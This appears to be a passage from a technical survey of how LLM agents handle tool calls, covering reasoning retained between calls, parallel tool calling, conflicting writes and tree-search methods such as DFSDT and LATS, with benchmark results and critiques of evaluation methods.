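These results suggest that keeping reasoning between calls matters little when a task is short and the model can easily reconstruct its conclusions. A long web search is different because the model may have ruled out many leads for reasons that no single observation contains. This fits M2's large gain on BrowseComp, but it doesn't explain why models of similar size differed so much on the same tasks. Differences in training are a likely cause, although Li and colleagues didn't vary training.

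### DeepTool without thinking

He and colleagues also measured the effect of the thinking itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated their training trajectories, and software sometimes inserted a fault, such as a typo in the code or a false timeout, so that the examples showed how to recover. They fine-tuned one version of each model on trajectories with long thoughts and another on trajectories without them, then trained the thinking version further with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

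| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, no thinking | Thinking | Thinking + RL | Qwen3-4B, no thinking | Thinking | Thinking + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 28.6 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| MATH500 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 84.7 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 39.2 | 49.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 50.9 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
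| HMMT 2025 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 43.8 |

Thinking raised all 14 scores, by an average of 12 points for the 7B model and 14 for the 4B. Reinforcement learning added about 5 and 3 points more, and lowered two of the scores. Its reward was unusual. At each step, training gave the model the correct history and compared its code with the reference code:

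reward = 2M / (|a| + |a*|)

where M is the length of the matching text and |a| and |a*| are the lengths of the two pieces of code. Output in the wrong format earned nothing. The model could think whatever it liked, since only the action counted, but different code that would also have worked earned less. This is closer to imitating actions than to rewarding outcomes.

The no-thinking models in the table had their own fine-tuning, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as the thinking models. This mostly answers a common objection to such experiments, that a model trained to think may do worse when it is stopped from thinking because it has learned to rely on the missing text. The objection still applies to another of the team's experiments, which limited how many tokens the thinking model could use at each step. With a very small limit, the thinking model could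 score below the no-thinking model, especially on harder problems.

The ablation still doesn't isolate the effect of thinking between calls. The no-thinking model wrote a short analysis before its code, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning. The thinking model's examples could also be about twice as long, which gave it more text to learn from. No version did all its thinking at the start, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from thinking between calls. In math problems, a model can also do much of the solving in its thoughts, without the tool.

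In one printed trajectory, the no-thinking model's shorter analysis led to a wrong answer. The task was to find the weight of a pizza, given two combinations of pizza and orange slices that weigh the same. The model did not convert half a cup of slices into pounds on one side of its equation. Python solved this equation correctly and confirmed that the two sides matched, but that observation could verify only the arithmetic, not the equation itself, and the model submitted the wrong answer. The thinking model set up the equation correctly in its first thought and then only had to fix a misspelled "import".

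### What current models keep

Providers now have different rules for earlier reasoning. This table follows the comparison that Li and colleagues made in November 2026.

| Provider | Form of the reasoning | Reasoning from earlier user requests | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted, usable only with OpenAI | Can stay in the context | Send it back |
| Anthropic | Readable summary, full text encrypted | The server removes it | Must send back reasoning from the current tool loop |
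| Google (Gemini) | Encrypted "thought signatures" | The server doesn't check for it | Omitting it can make results worse |
| DeepSeek | Plain text | The interface ignores it | Discard it |

DeepSeek's row covers only reasoning from earlier user requests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the reasoning as long as only tool results arrive. When the user sends a new message, it deletes the reasoning but keeps the tool calls and their results. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash also keeps earlier reasoning only when it is using tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*.

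Other Chinese open-weight developers have made different choices. MiniMax tells developers to send back all of M2's reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard chat templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove reasoning from earlier turns. Qwen3.8-Flash, however, can keep it even in ordinary conversation.

The software around a model can override these rules by accident. MiniMax found that many applications were discarding M2's reasoning because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send it back. Some agent frameworks, including Roo Code and Terminus, present tool results as user messages, which triggers DeepSeek-V3.2's deletion rule after every call. DeepSeek recommends its non-thinking models for these frameworks. A service that switches between providers mid-task usually has to drop the reasoning, since one company's model can't read another's encrypted reasoning.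 The same model can therefore get different scores in two agent frameworks with identical tools.

### Reasoning while a tool runs

Even with interleaved thinking, an agent stops reasoning while it writes a call and waits for the result. *Second Thought*, published in August 2026 by Sun, Yang and colleagues (a different team from the two led by a Sun in the previous section), proposed using this time to reason. As soon as the agent finishes a thought, four copies of the model write short notes in parallel. One checks the assumptions behind the plan, another recalls relevant details from earlier, a third prepares for possible results and the last suggests alternatives. When the result arrives, software stops all four and adds the finished notes to the observation. Each note has to make sense on its own, so an interruption loses at most one unfinished note per copy.

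The researchers timed the agent on 50 software bugs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The median time per task fell by 10.9%, from 256.9 to 229.0 seconds, mainly because the agent wrote less in its main line of reasoning. In a separate replay, it wrote 196 tokens of reasoning in the next turn with the notes and 317 without them.

Across three models and three benchmarks, seven of the nine differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The other two were gains on Terminal-Bench, from 39.3% to 51.7% for Qwen3.6-Plus (11 more of the 89 tasks solved) and from 49.4% to 59.6% for MiniMax-M3 (9 more). In a control condition, the agent had to do at least as much extra reasoning in its main thoughts. With parallel notes, it scored 2 to 6 points higher in all four cases where this control was possible, and it wrote far less text in sequence.

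The method costs more because every copy has to read the whole context. On the software bugs, four copies raised the cost per task by 66 to 182%, depending on the model, and a single copy raised it by 16 to 36%. The copies also have little time to write. Tools took an average of 1.27 seconds per turn in the timing test, and only 28.7% of turns across all the experiments produced any finished notes. When the agent had to wait for all four copies to finish, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 56.7% of the software bugs instead of 52.0%, but the time saving was lost. Slower tools would give the copies longer to write without making the agent wait.

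## Several calls in each turn of a loop

An agent can also spend less time waiting by making several calls before it stops to read any results. This is parallel tool calling. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, define it by changing one part of the ReAct loop. At turn t, the model writes one thought rₜ and then a set of m calls:

Aₜ = {aₜ⁽¹⁾, …, aₜ⁽ᵐ⁾}

Software runs the calls and returns a set of observations, Oₜ, which the model reads together before its next thought. If x is the user's request and the model answers at turn T, the trajectory is

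τ = (x, (r₁, A₁, O₁), …, (r_T₋₁, A_T₋₁, O_T₋₁), (r_T, answer))

Each call in Aₜ can depend on x and on any observation from O₁ to Oₜ₋₁, but not on anything in Oₜ. Parallel calling ranges from an ordinary ReAct loop, where m is 1 at every turn, to one-step prediction, where the model writes every call in the first turn and then answers.

Calls are "parallel" when the model issues them in the same turn, even if software then runs them one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, developers choose the order in which the calls run but should return all the results in one message. Returning them in separate messages makes the model less likely to issue several calls at once later. Both Anthropic and OpenAI allow several calls per turn by default and let developers limit the model to one.

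### Which calls can share a turn

Suppose a user asks who designed the older of Tower Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge. The agent needs two independent searches for the opening years, and then a third search for the designer, which depends on both results.

| Turn | One call per turn | Parallel calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for Tower Bridge's opening year: 1894 | Search for both opening years: 1894 and 1883 |
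| 2 | Search for the Brooklyn Bridge's opening year: 1883 | Search for the Brooklyn Bridge's designer: John Roebling |
| 3 | Search for the Brooklyn Bridge's designer: John Roebling | Answer |
| 4 | Answer | |

The third search can't join the first two because the choice of bridge depends on their results. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data, applies the same rule that no call in a group may need another's output. If a task has K calls and its longest chain of dependencies has D calls, a one-call loop needs K turns before the answer and parallel calling needs at least D. Here K is 3 and D is 2. In the poster problem both are 4, so parallel calling saves no turns.

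The model could get around the rule in two ways. It could search for both designers in the first turn as well, which saves a turn but makes one unnecessary search. It could also use placeholders, as in a planned dependency graph. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses them in the loop by letting a call refer to the output of an earlier call in the same turn. But a placeholder that copies an opening year wouldn't be enough here, because something has to compare the two years first.

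Parallel calling saves time by reducing the number of generations and by running searches at the same time. Suppose that each generation takes five seconds and each search takes two. The one-call agent needs four generations and three searches, or 26 seconds. The parallel agent needs three generations and waits for searches twice, or 19 seconds. Skipping a generation saves five of the seven seconds, and running searches at the same time saves the other two.

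### The Wide and Deep study

In a February 2026 study, Lin and colleagues controlled the number of tool calls per turn. Before each turn, they instructed the model to make either m or m + 1 calls if it needed any. They tested GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models could search the web and extract information from pages, and on Humanity's Last Exam they could also run Python.

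The most detailed results are for GPT-5 on the first 100 BrowseComp tasks. With a limit of 100 turns, the agent that made one call per turn got 66% right, cost $102.50 in total and took an average of 1,523 seconds per task. With three calls per turn, it got 68% right, cost $65.70 and took 904 seconds. It needed about half as many turns per task (23.8 instead of 45.7) but made more calls (roughly 70 instead of 45). The saving therefore came from running the model less often, which more than offset the cost of the extra searches.

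The next table shows accuracy in percent for different turn limits, with the average number of turns in parentheses. Without tools, GPT-5 got 8% right.

| Turn limit | 1 call per turn | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 (9.7) | 45 (9.6) | 48 (9.2) | 53 (9.1) | 56 (10.0) |
| 25 | 55 (20.3) | 62 (17.4) | 68 (16.0) | 65 (15.6) | 67 (13.4) |
| 50 | 60 (31.9) | 63 (26.5) | 66 (21.0) | 64 (18.4) | 65 (15.7) |
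| 100 | 66 (45.7) | 68 (27.1) | 68 (23.8) | 60 (19.9) | 63 (15.2) |
| 150 | 70 (49.8) | 66 (26.2) | 73 (21.0) | n/a | n/a |

With a limit of 10 turns, every increase in the number of calls per turn raised accuracy. With 100 turns, two or three calls did best, and five or eight did slightly worse than one. Each figure comes from 100 tasks and has a standard error of almost five points. The 12-point rise in the first row is probably real because it is steady, but the differences in the 100-turn row could easily be due to chance. The savings in time and money are much clearer than any gain in accuracy.

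The turn limits also favor wide batches, because an agent that makes eight calls per turn can gather far more information in 10 turns than one that makes a single call. Wide batches look worse when agents are compared by their number of calls. An agent making five calls per turn, with a limit of 10 turns, used about 40 calls per task and got 53% right, while one making a single call per turn, with a limit of 50 turns, used about 31 calls and got 60% right. A search that can build on earlier results seems to help more than another search in the same batch, which is consistent with the argument for feedback. But batches of three did about as well as single calls. With a limit of 25 turns, the three-call agent made about 45 calls and got 68% right, close to the 66% that the one-call agent got with the same number of calls.

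Lin and colleagues report similar benefits for Gemini and Claude on BrowseComp and for GPT-5 on the other two benchmarks. On the full BrowseComp benchmark, GPT-5 scored 62.2% at medium effort with parallel calls, compared with 54.9% at high effort in OpenAI's earlier report. The two tests used different agent software, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of parallel calling.

Making three calls per turn helped two open models only slightly. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 38% to 39%, or one more task, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 8% to 11%, or three more. DeepSeek's average number of turns fell from 78.0 to 52.5, but Qwen's rose from 18.5 to 52.1. The researchers suspect that open models need better training in parallel calling.

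### Fewer calls as the task goes on

The researchers also varied the number of calls within a task, again with GPT-5 and a limit of 100 turns.

| Schedule | Accuracy (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Always one call | 66 | 45.7 |
| Always three calls | 68 | 23.8 |
| One call, rising to two after turn 25 and three after turn 50 | 63 | 36.5 |
| Three calls, falling to two after turn 25 and one after turn 50 | 74 | 23.5 |
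| Model chooses one to four | 72 | 26.6 |

They conclude that agents should explore broadly at first, then narrow their search. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The falling schedule and the constant schedule both made three calls per turn for the first 25 turns. The average run under the falling schedule ended before then, so many runs probably never reached the turns where the two differ. The constant schedule scored 68% with a limit of 100 turns and 73% with a limit of 150, although its runs were usually far shorter than either limit. Chance could therefore account for most of the six-point gain.

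The researchers also conclude that a model can't find the best number of calls itself, but they base this on a difference of two tasks. When the model chose the number, it first estimated its progress from 0 to 100%, and the prompt advised it to make more calls early on.

### Three explanations from the trajectories

By reading trajectories, Lin and colleagues found three ways in which parallel calls could raise accuracy.

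One advantage of making several calls per turn is that the agent sees more sources and can pick the best. For example, two agents were asked what share of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held in 2021, according to the United Nations. The agent that made one call per turn took 22.25% from a single database. The agent that made parallel calls found several sources and chose the UN's statistical yearbook, which gave the correct figure, 24.3%.

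Repeated calls can also expose an unreliable tool. In a search for Virginia Tech's tuition, the page reader retrieved nothing from a PDF, and the model that summarized pages made up an answer. The one-call agent accepted it. The parallel agent had requested the information in several ways, got conflicting answers, and searched elsewhere.

The third is that the agent splits a complicated query into simpler ones. One question described a soccer match from the early 1990s by its Brazilian referee, its yellow cards and its substitutions. The one-call agent put nearly all of these details into one query and got poor results. The parallel agent ran separate searches for the matches that two Brazilian referees handled at the 1990 and 1994 World Cups.

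A one-call agent could do all of these things over several turns. The instruction to make three calls may have led the model to compare sources and break up queries when it otherwise wouldn't have. The researchers don't report how often each pattern occurred, so we can't tell from the examples how much each pattern contributed to any gain.

### Training a model to search in parallel

Models can learn to batch calls without direct reward for it. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model to answer questions with at most five turns and five searches per turn. The reward depended on the answer and its format. After training with one system prompt, the model searched in parallel on 91% of turns when given that prompt. It did so on 45% of turns with other prompts that requested or suggested parallel search, and on 2% with prompts that did neither.

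One method mostly solved this problem by replacing each training prompt once the model had learned to search in parallel with it. The best version searched in parallel on 89% of turns with prompts not used in training, and answered 51.3% of questions correctly. But a version trained on three fixed prompts searched in parallel on only 2% of those turns and still got 49.6%, so parallel searching seems to have added little accuracy on these questions. The gap was larger on a separate shopping task, where the best version scored 43.7% and the best fixed-prompt version scored 38.1%.

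### Gaia2: less time, about the same accuracy

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared ReAct with parallel calling in a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Execution tasks require a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. Time tasks have deadlines. For example, an agent might have to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model writes. The table shows the changes from ReAct to parallel calling.

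| Model | Tasks | ReAct accuracy (%) | Parallel accuracy (%) | Change in seconds | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Execution | 13.8 | 7.5 | +71 | +1,786 |
| | Time | 1.2 | 2.0 | −3 | +2,240 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Execution | 57.9 | 59.7 | −68 | −345 |
| | Time | 8.1 | 9.5 | −8 | +33 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | Execution | 31.9 | 34.9 | −64 | −160 |
| | Time | 5.2 | 6.7 | +23 | +1,030 |
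| GPT-5 (low effort) | Execution | 52.7 | 51.7 | −435 | −5,109 |
| | Time | 2.3 | 1.0 | −207 | −4,425 |

Only Llama's drop on Execution tasks is clearly larger than chance. Froger and colleagues conclude that parallel calling makes agents more efficient but not more accurate. This is a fair summary for GPT-5 at low effort, but output tokens rose in four of the eight rows. GPT-5 at low effort probably saved so many tokens because it reasoned before each step and took 13 fewer steps on Execution tasks. In the ReAct runs, the software also discarded that reasoning after every step, so the model often had to start reasoning again.

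The difference from the Wide and Deep study makes sense because an extra search in a research task can turn up new evidence. In an Execution task, the request determines which changes the agent must make, so batching them can save time but adds no information.

Parallel calling didn't solve the Time tasks either, even though some of them require several actions at nearly the same moment. Generation speed mattered far more. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model wrote, Claude 4 Sonnet's score in the ordinary ReAct loop rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

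### E-Bench: calls per turn and tokens

More recent models differ greatly in how many calls they batch in each turn. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, July 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. An attempt passes only if the final database is exactly right. The table covers 265 of these tasks, and its calls per turn are calculated from the two columns before it.

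| Model | Calls per task | Turns per task | Calls per turn | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 59.0 | 30.4 | 1.9 | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.7 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 52.7 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 49.4 | 25.7 | 1.9 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.8 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 36.5 |

Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 made almost the same number of calls, but Grok took more than twice as many turns. Across all 323 tasks, Grok and Seed 2.1 Pro averaged 1.18 million tokens per task, while the models that made at least four calls per turn averaged 0.44 million.

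Most of this gap probably comes from rereading the context. Suppose a task has a 2,000-token prompt and needs 12 calls, each of which returns 1,000 tokens. With one call per turn, the model runs 13 times, including once for the final answer, and reads 104,000 tokens. With three calls per turn, it runs five times and reads 40,000. The comparison between models is only a correlation, since the models differ in many other ways, but this arithmetic applies to any loop that resends the full context at every turn.

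Grok used more tokens than GPT-5.5 but cost less per task ($0.50 against $1.79) because its prices are lower. Batching is also a poor predictor of accuracy, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro batched its calls and came last. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern among six open models in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, sent 1.87 queries per search turn, while the second most accurate, Kimi K2.6, sent 1.01.

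For very large batches, code may be a better choice. When Zheng and colleagues let the models write programs that called the tools, the average number of turns fell from 14.9 to 9.9, and accuracy rose for all 11 models. In a small test in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), one model's accuracy with ordinary parallel calls fell when a task needed more than 13 of them, but the model still made nearly every required call when it used code.

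### Dependent calls sent too early

A model that batches calls has to recognize which ones depend on each other, and models often get this wrong. In *CostBench* (2025), most failed calls were to tools whose inputs weren't ready yet. For example, after finding candidate locations, a model might skip the first refinement step and call the second. Dependency errors were also the most common failure for GPT-5.4 in one part of *RecToolBench* (2026), a test of shopping and other recommendations. These errors can also happen when a model makes one call per turn, but then it has a chance to read each result before making the next call.

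If a premature call fails with an error, the agent loses little, because it can repeat the call on the next turn. A guessed argument is worse because the call may succeed and return misleading information. In the bridge example, a model that searched for Tower Bridge's designer in the first turn would get a valid result about the wrong bridge.

Anthropic suggests running such a batch in order, stopping at the first failure and telling the model which calls didn't run. Developers can also add "Only batch tool calls that are independent of each other" to the prompt. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a small model that batched calls without regard to dependencies did no better than serial ReAct, so recognizing dependencies seems to matter more than batching itself.

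### Conflicting changes to shared state

Two calls can interfere even if neither uses the other's output. They are safe to run together only if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats parallel reads, such as web searches, as relatively safe and parallel writes as risky.

*CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, distinguishes two kinds of write. A blind write sets a value regardless of the old one. If one call moves a meeting to 3 p.m. and another moves it to 4 p.m., the final time depends on which call finishes last. A read-modify-write calculates the new value from the existing one. If an account holds $100 and two calls add $20 and $30, both may read the balance before either saves its new total. The account then ends up with $120 or $130 instead of $150.

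The simplest remedy is to run writes in sequence, even if the model issued them together. Anthropic requires this for its computer and browser tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* goes further by requiring each tool to declare what it changes and allowing a destructive call to run only in a turn after the user confirms it.

Running the calls in order doesn't help if the model chose the wrong write, because it chose them all before it could read the first result. Mistaken writes are also easy to leave in place. In one E-Bench task, Tencent's Hy3 model had to mark a friend as a favorite. It set the wrong field, later noticed the problem and set the right one, but failed the task because it never cleared the first.

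Even independent reads can cause problems if they compete for limited capacity. *PeakBench* (2026) found that sending every available call at once was fast but could overload shared resources. A scheduler that took capacity into account avoided the overload and kept much of the speed.

### Wasted calls

An agent that has already sent a batch can't cancel the rest when the first result answers the question. If each search has an independent chance q of finding the answer, an agent that searches one at a time, up to m times, makes an average of

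(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ) / q

searches. With q = 0.5 and m = 3, that is 1.75 searches over 1.75 turns, compared with three searches in one turn for the parallel agent. Both agents have the same 87.5% chance of success. The extra 1.25 searches are worth paying for if searches are cheap and turns are slow, but not if each search returns a long page that the model has to reread for the rest of the task.

This calculation assumes that the searches differ, but some models repeat them. In *RecToolBench*, Llama models often made identical calls, and OpenAI recommends turning off parallel calling for one version of GPT-4.1 nano because it sometimes calls the same tool several times. Liu and colleagues found that most searches in long research tasks added no new evidence, and that the best agents sent far fewer redundant queries. By contrast, on one set of tasks in *RecToolBench*, small models made one call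 per round until they ran out of rounds, even when they could have made several calls in the same round.

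## Searching a tree of tool calls

Sending several calls at once lets an agent try several options, but all the results, including the useless ones, end up in the same trajectory. With tree search, the agent can abandon a sequence of calls and continue from an earlier point. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, gives the usual argument for tree search, which is that a ReAct agent moves in one direction and can overlook better alternatives.

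The best-known method of this kind for tool calls is DFSDT, short for depth-first search-based decision tree. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) designed it in *ToolLLM* to produce training data. They had collected 16,464 functions from real web services and generated requests that used them, and they needed a working sequence of calls for each request. Even GPT-4 often failed to find one with ReAct. The researchers attributed these failures to early mistakes that led to further mistakes, and to ReAct exploring only one path.

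### How DFSDT works

Each node in the tree contains a thought, a call and the call's result. To choose the next call, the model reads the path from the root to the current node. The search has five steps:

1. The root contains the user's request and the tool descriptions.
2. The model writes a thought and a call. Software runs the call and adds the result as a new node below the current one.
3. The model continues from the new node until it calls a special "Finish" function, which either submits an answer or gives up.
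4. If the model gives up, the software returns to an earlier node, shows the model the calls it has already tried there, and asks for a different one.
5. The search stops at the first path that ends in an answer, or when the budget runs out.

A textbook depth-first search generates several children at each node, ranks them and follows the best. Ranking n children by comparing them in pairs requires on the order of n log n extra requests to the model. Qin and colleagues found that the first child was usually the best, so DFSDT skips the ranking and generates a second child only after the first has failed. If the model never abandons a path, DFSDT behaves just like ReAct.

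### A tree with one failed branch

In this invented example, a user asks when the Glasgow soccer club Rangers next play.

| Node | Parent | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | The user's request |
| 1 | 0 | Search teams for "Rangers" | Texas Rangers, baseball, team 11 |
| 2 | 1 | Get the schedule for team 11 | Baseball games only |
| 3 | 2 | Give up | Software returns to node 0 |
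| 4 | 0 | Search teams for "Rangers FC Glasgow" | Rangers FC, soccer, team 52 |
| 5 | 4 | Get the schedule for team 52 | Saturday, 3 p.m. |
| 6 | 5 | Answer "Saturday at 3 p.m." | Search ends |

When the model chooses the call at node 4, its context contains the request and a note that it has already searched for "Rangers". The context does not contain the baseball schedule. The successful path is 0, 4, 5, 6. The failed branch doubled the number of ordinary calls from two to four.

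Qin and colleagues chose depth-first search because they needed only one valid path per request. Breadth-first search explores every option at one level before going deeper. With three options at each node and a solution four calls deep, it would make 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 calls before reaching the fourth level. Depth-first search needs only four calls if its first choice at each level is right. But it can use all its allowed calls below a bad first choice, and it stops at the first answer it reaches even if another branch would lead to a better one.

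### The equal-cost control

The original results looked very strong. This table shows ChatGPT's pass rates, in percent, on three kinds of request. A "tool" here is a group of related functions.

| Method | One tool | Several tools, same category | Several tools, same collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| Repeated ReAct at equal cost | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
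| DFSDT | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

Because DFSDT makes more calls than a single ReAct run, the researchers also reran ReAct until its total cost matched DFSDT's, and counted a pass if any run found a valid solution. The extra attempts account for 9.2 points of DFSDT's 28.5-point lead over a single ReAct run, and the search itself accounts for the other 19.3.

Repeating ReAct helped surprisingly little. Two independent attempts, each with a 35.3% chance of success, would pass 58% of the time. The repeated runs probably failed on many of the same requests for the same reasons. DFSDT addresses this by asking the model for a different call, but the repeated ReAct runs did not include that instruction. The control therefore doesn't separate the benefit of branching from the benefit of telling the model what it has already tried.

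In a further experiment, DFSDT raised GPT-4's average pass rate from 57.2% to 71.1%. ChatGPT with DFSDT scored 64.8%, higher than GPT-4 with ReAct.

### When giving up counts as a pass

These pass rates come from ToolEval, which has ChatGPT judge each trajectory at least four times and takes the majority verdict. Qin and colleagues report that ToolEval's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 87.1% of pass judgments and 80.3% of comparisons between two trajectories.

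ToolEval's rules favor tree search. If ToolEval classifies a task as unsolvable, an agent that gives up passes. On a solvable task, an agent that gives up still passes if it has tried all the tools extensively and found nothing useful, but it fails if it has made only a few calls. In comparisons, trying more tools counts in an agent's favor. ToolEval's agreement with humans shows that it applies such rules much as people would, but not that the rules measure completed tasks. *AnyTool* (2024) criticized the pass rate as artificially high because it counts unsolvable requests as solved.

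Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024; not the *MCP-AgentBench* team) showed in *StableToolBench* how much this could matter. They ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks three times with a single chain of calls and three times with depth-first search. The table averages each method's three runs.

| Measure | Single chain | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 34.0% | 50.7% |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 18.3 | 19.7 |
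| Tasks judged unsolvable | 30.7 | 60.3 |

The pass rate rose by almost 17 points, but the number of solved answers barely changed. The judge labeled about 30 more tasks unsolvable when given the results of the search, even though the tasks were the same. Those tasks passed by default, which accounts for about 15 of the 17 points.

The judge also did worse against Guo and colleagues' human labels than in the original study. GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a task was solvable in 65% of cases, whether an answer solved it in 68%, and which of two answers was better in 56%, only slightly better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80%, 74% and 78%. Each sample contained only 50 to 100 cases.

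### StableToolBench's results

ToolBench also relied on live services, and by early 2024 only 44.4% of the calls in a test of its functions succeeded. StableToolBench uses a stored response when it has one. Otherwise it calls the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 generates a response from the documentation. Three models voted on which of the original 1,100 tasks were solvable, leaving a fixed set of 765. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers.

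| Model | Single chain (%) | Depth-first search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.1 | 60.6 |
| ToolLLaMA | 33.9 | 46.6 |

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned ToolLLaMA, a small model, on paths found by DFSDT. Search helped all four models, so its benefit didn't come only from the old rules. But this comparison didn't control for the extra computation that search uses, and the judge was wrong about roughly a quarter of answers in the human check. GPT-4 Turbo gained the least, and its win rate against a common baseline fell slightly, from 71.3% to 70.2%.

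A later version of the benchmark, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), adds a score from a trained judge that reads only the request and the final answer, so an agent can't earn credit on it just by exploring. The judge agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time on a small sample.

### Nearly three times the tokens

In *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) judged success without ToolEval. Experts chose the tools each task required, and an agent succeeded if it used all of them. The table shows results for two sets of 200 single-tool tasks from ToolBench, one with new requests and the other with tools that weren't in ToolBench's training data.

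| Model and task set | ReAct success (%) | DFSDT success (%) | ReAct tokens | DFSDT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new requests | 54.0 | 69.5 | 15,032 | 37,328 |
| GPT-3.5, new tools | 55.0 | 67.5 | 16,270 | 45,443 |
| DeepSeek, new requests | 40.0 | 55.0 | 17,815 | 47,382 |
| DeepSeek, new tools | 41.0 | 54.0 | 17,211 | 49,095 |

DFSDT added 12.5 to 15.5 points and used 2.5 to 2.9 times as many tokens. The measure may still be biased toward search, since an agent that tries more branches is likely to use more of the listed tools. Giving a single ReAct run more steps raised GPT-3.5's success rate on the new requests from 32.5% with six steps to 54.0% with twelve, but the rate fell to 51.5% with fourteen.

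Search also raised the share of DeepSeek's calls that named a nonexistent tool, from under 1% to 17% on the new requests and 19% on the new tools. Each task offered only about five functions, so repeatedly asking the model for a different call may have led it to make up functions.

### Choosing branches by estimated value

DFSDT goes back only when the model gives up. Other methods score the branches and switch whenever another looks more promising. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, introduced LATS, which adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in Go programs. From the root down, LATS repeatedly picks the child with the highest value of

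UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the estimated value of child s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets how much the search favors less-explored branches. Suppose w is 1 and the parent has 10 visits. A child with value 0.7 and 8 visits scores 1.24, while a child with value 0.5 and 2 visits scores 1.57. The search picks the second child because its low estimate is based on only two visits.

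When LATS reaches a node with no children, it samples several possible calls (five in most experiments), runs them and gives each new node an initial value:

V(s) = λ LM(s) + (1 − λ) SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's own rating of the trajectory, SC(s) is higher if the model proposed the same call repeatedly, and λ sets their relative weight. LATS then follows the most promising nodes to the end of a trajectory and uses the outcome to update the average value of every node on the path. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the reflection stays in its context for later attempts.

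On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 got 32% right with ReAct, 38% with the best of 50 ReAct attempts and 63% with LATS, which was also limited to 50 trajectories. But the agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct, which it wouldn't have when answering a real user's question. The 63% is therefore closer to pass@50 than to ordinary accuracy. LATS also used many tokens, about 173,000 per question even when it succeeded.

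The HumanEval programming benchmark provides better evidence, because the agent had to write its own tests to check its programs. With GPT-3.5, LATS solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 56.9% for ReAct. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7%, only slightly more than the 91.0% solved by Reflexion, a simpler method that retries after writing reflections.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ToolChain*, used A* search, which always extends the unfinished path with the lowest estimated total cost:

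f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The cost so far, g(n), adds up a penalty for every call on the path:

g(n) = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)^α (1 − qᵢ)^(1−α)

Here mᵢ measures how closely the plan up to call i resembles plans that worked before, qᵢ is the share of the model's samples that proposed the same call, and α sets their relative weight. A call that scores high on both measures therefore adds little cost. The estimated remaining cost, h(n), has the same form, but its two scores measure how late the call usually appears in past plans and how much of an imagined complete plan the agent has already covered.

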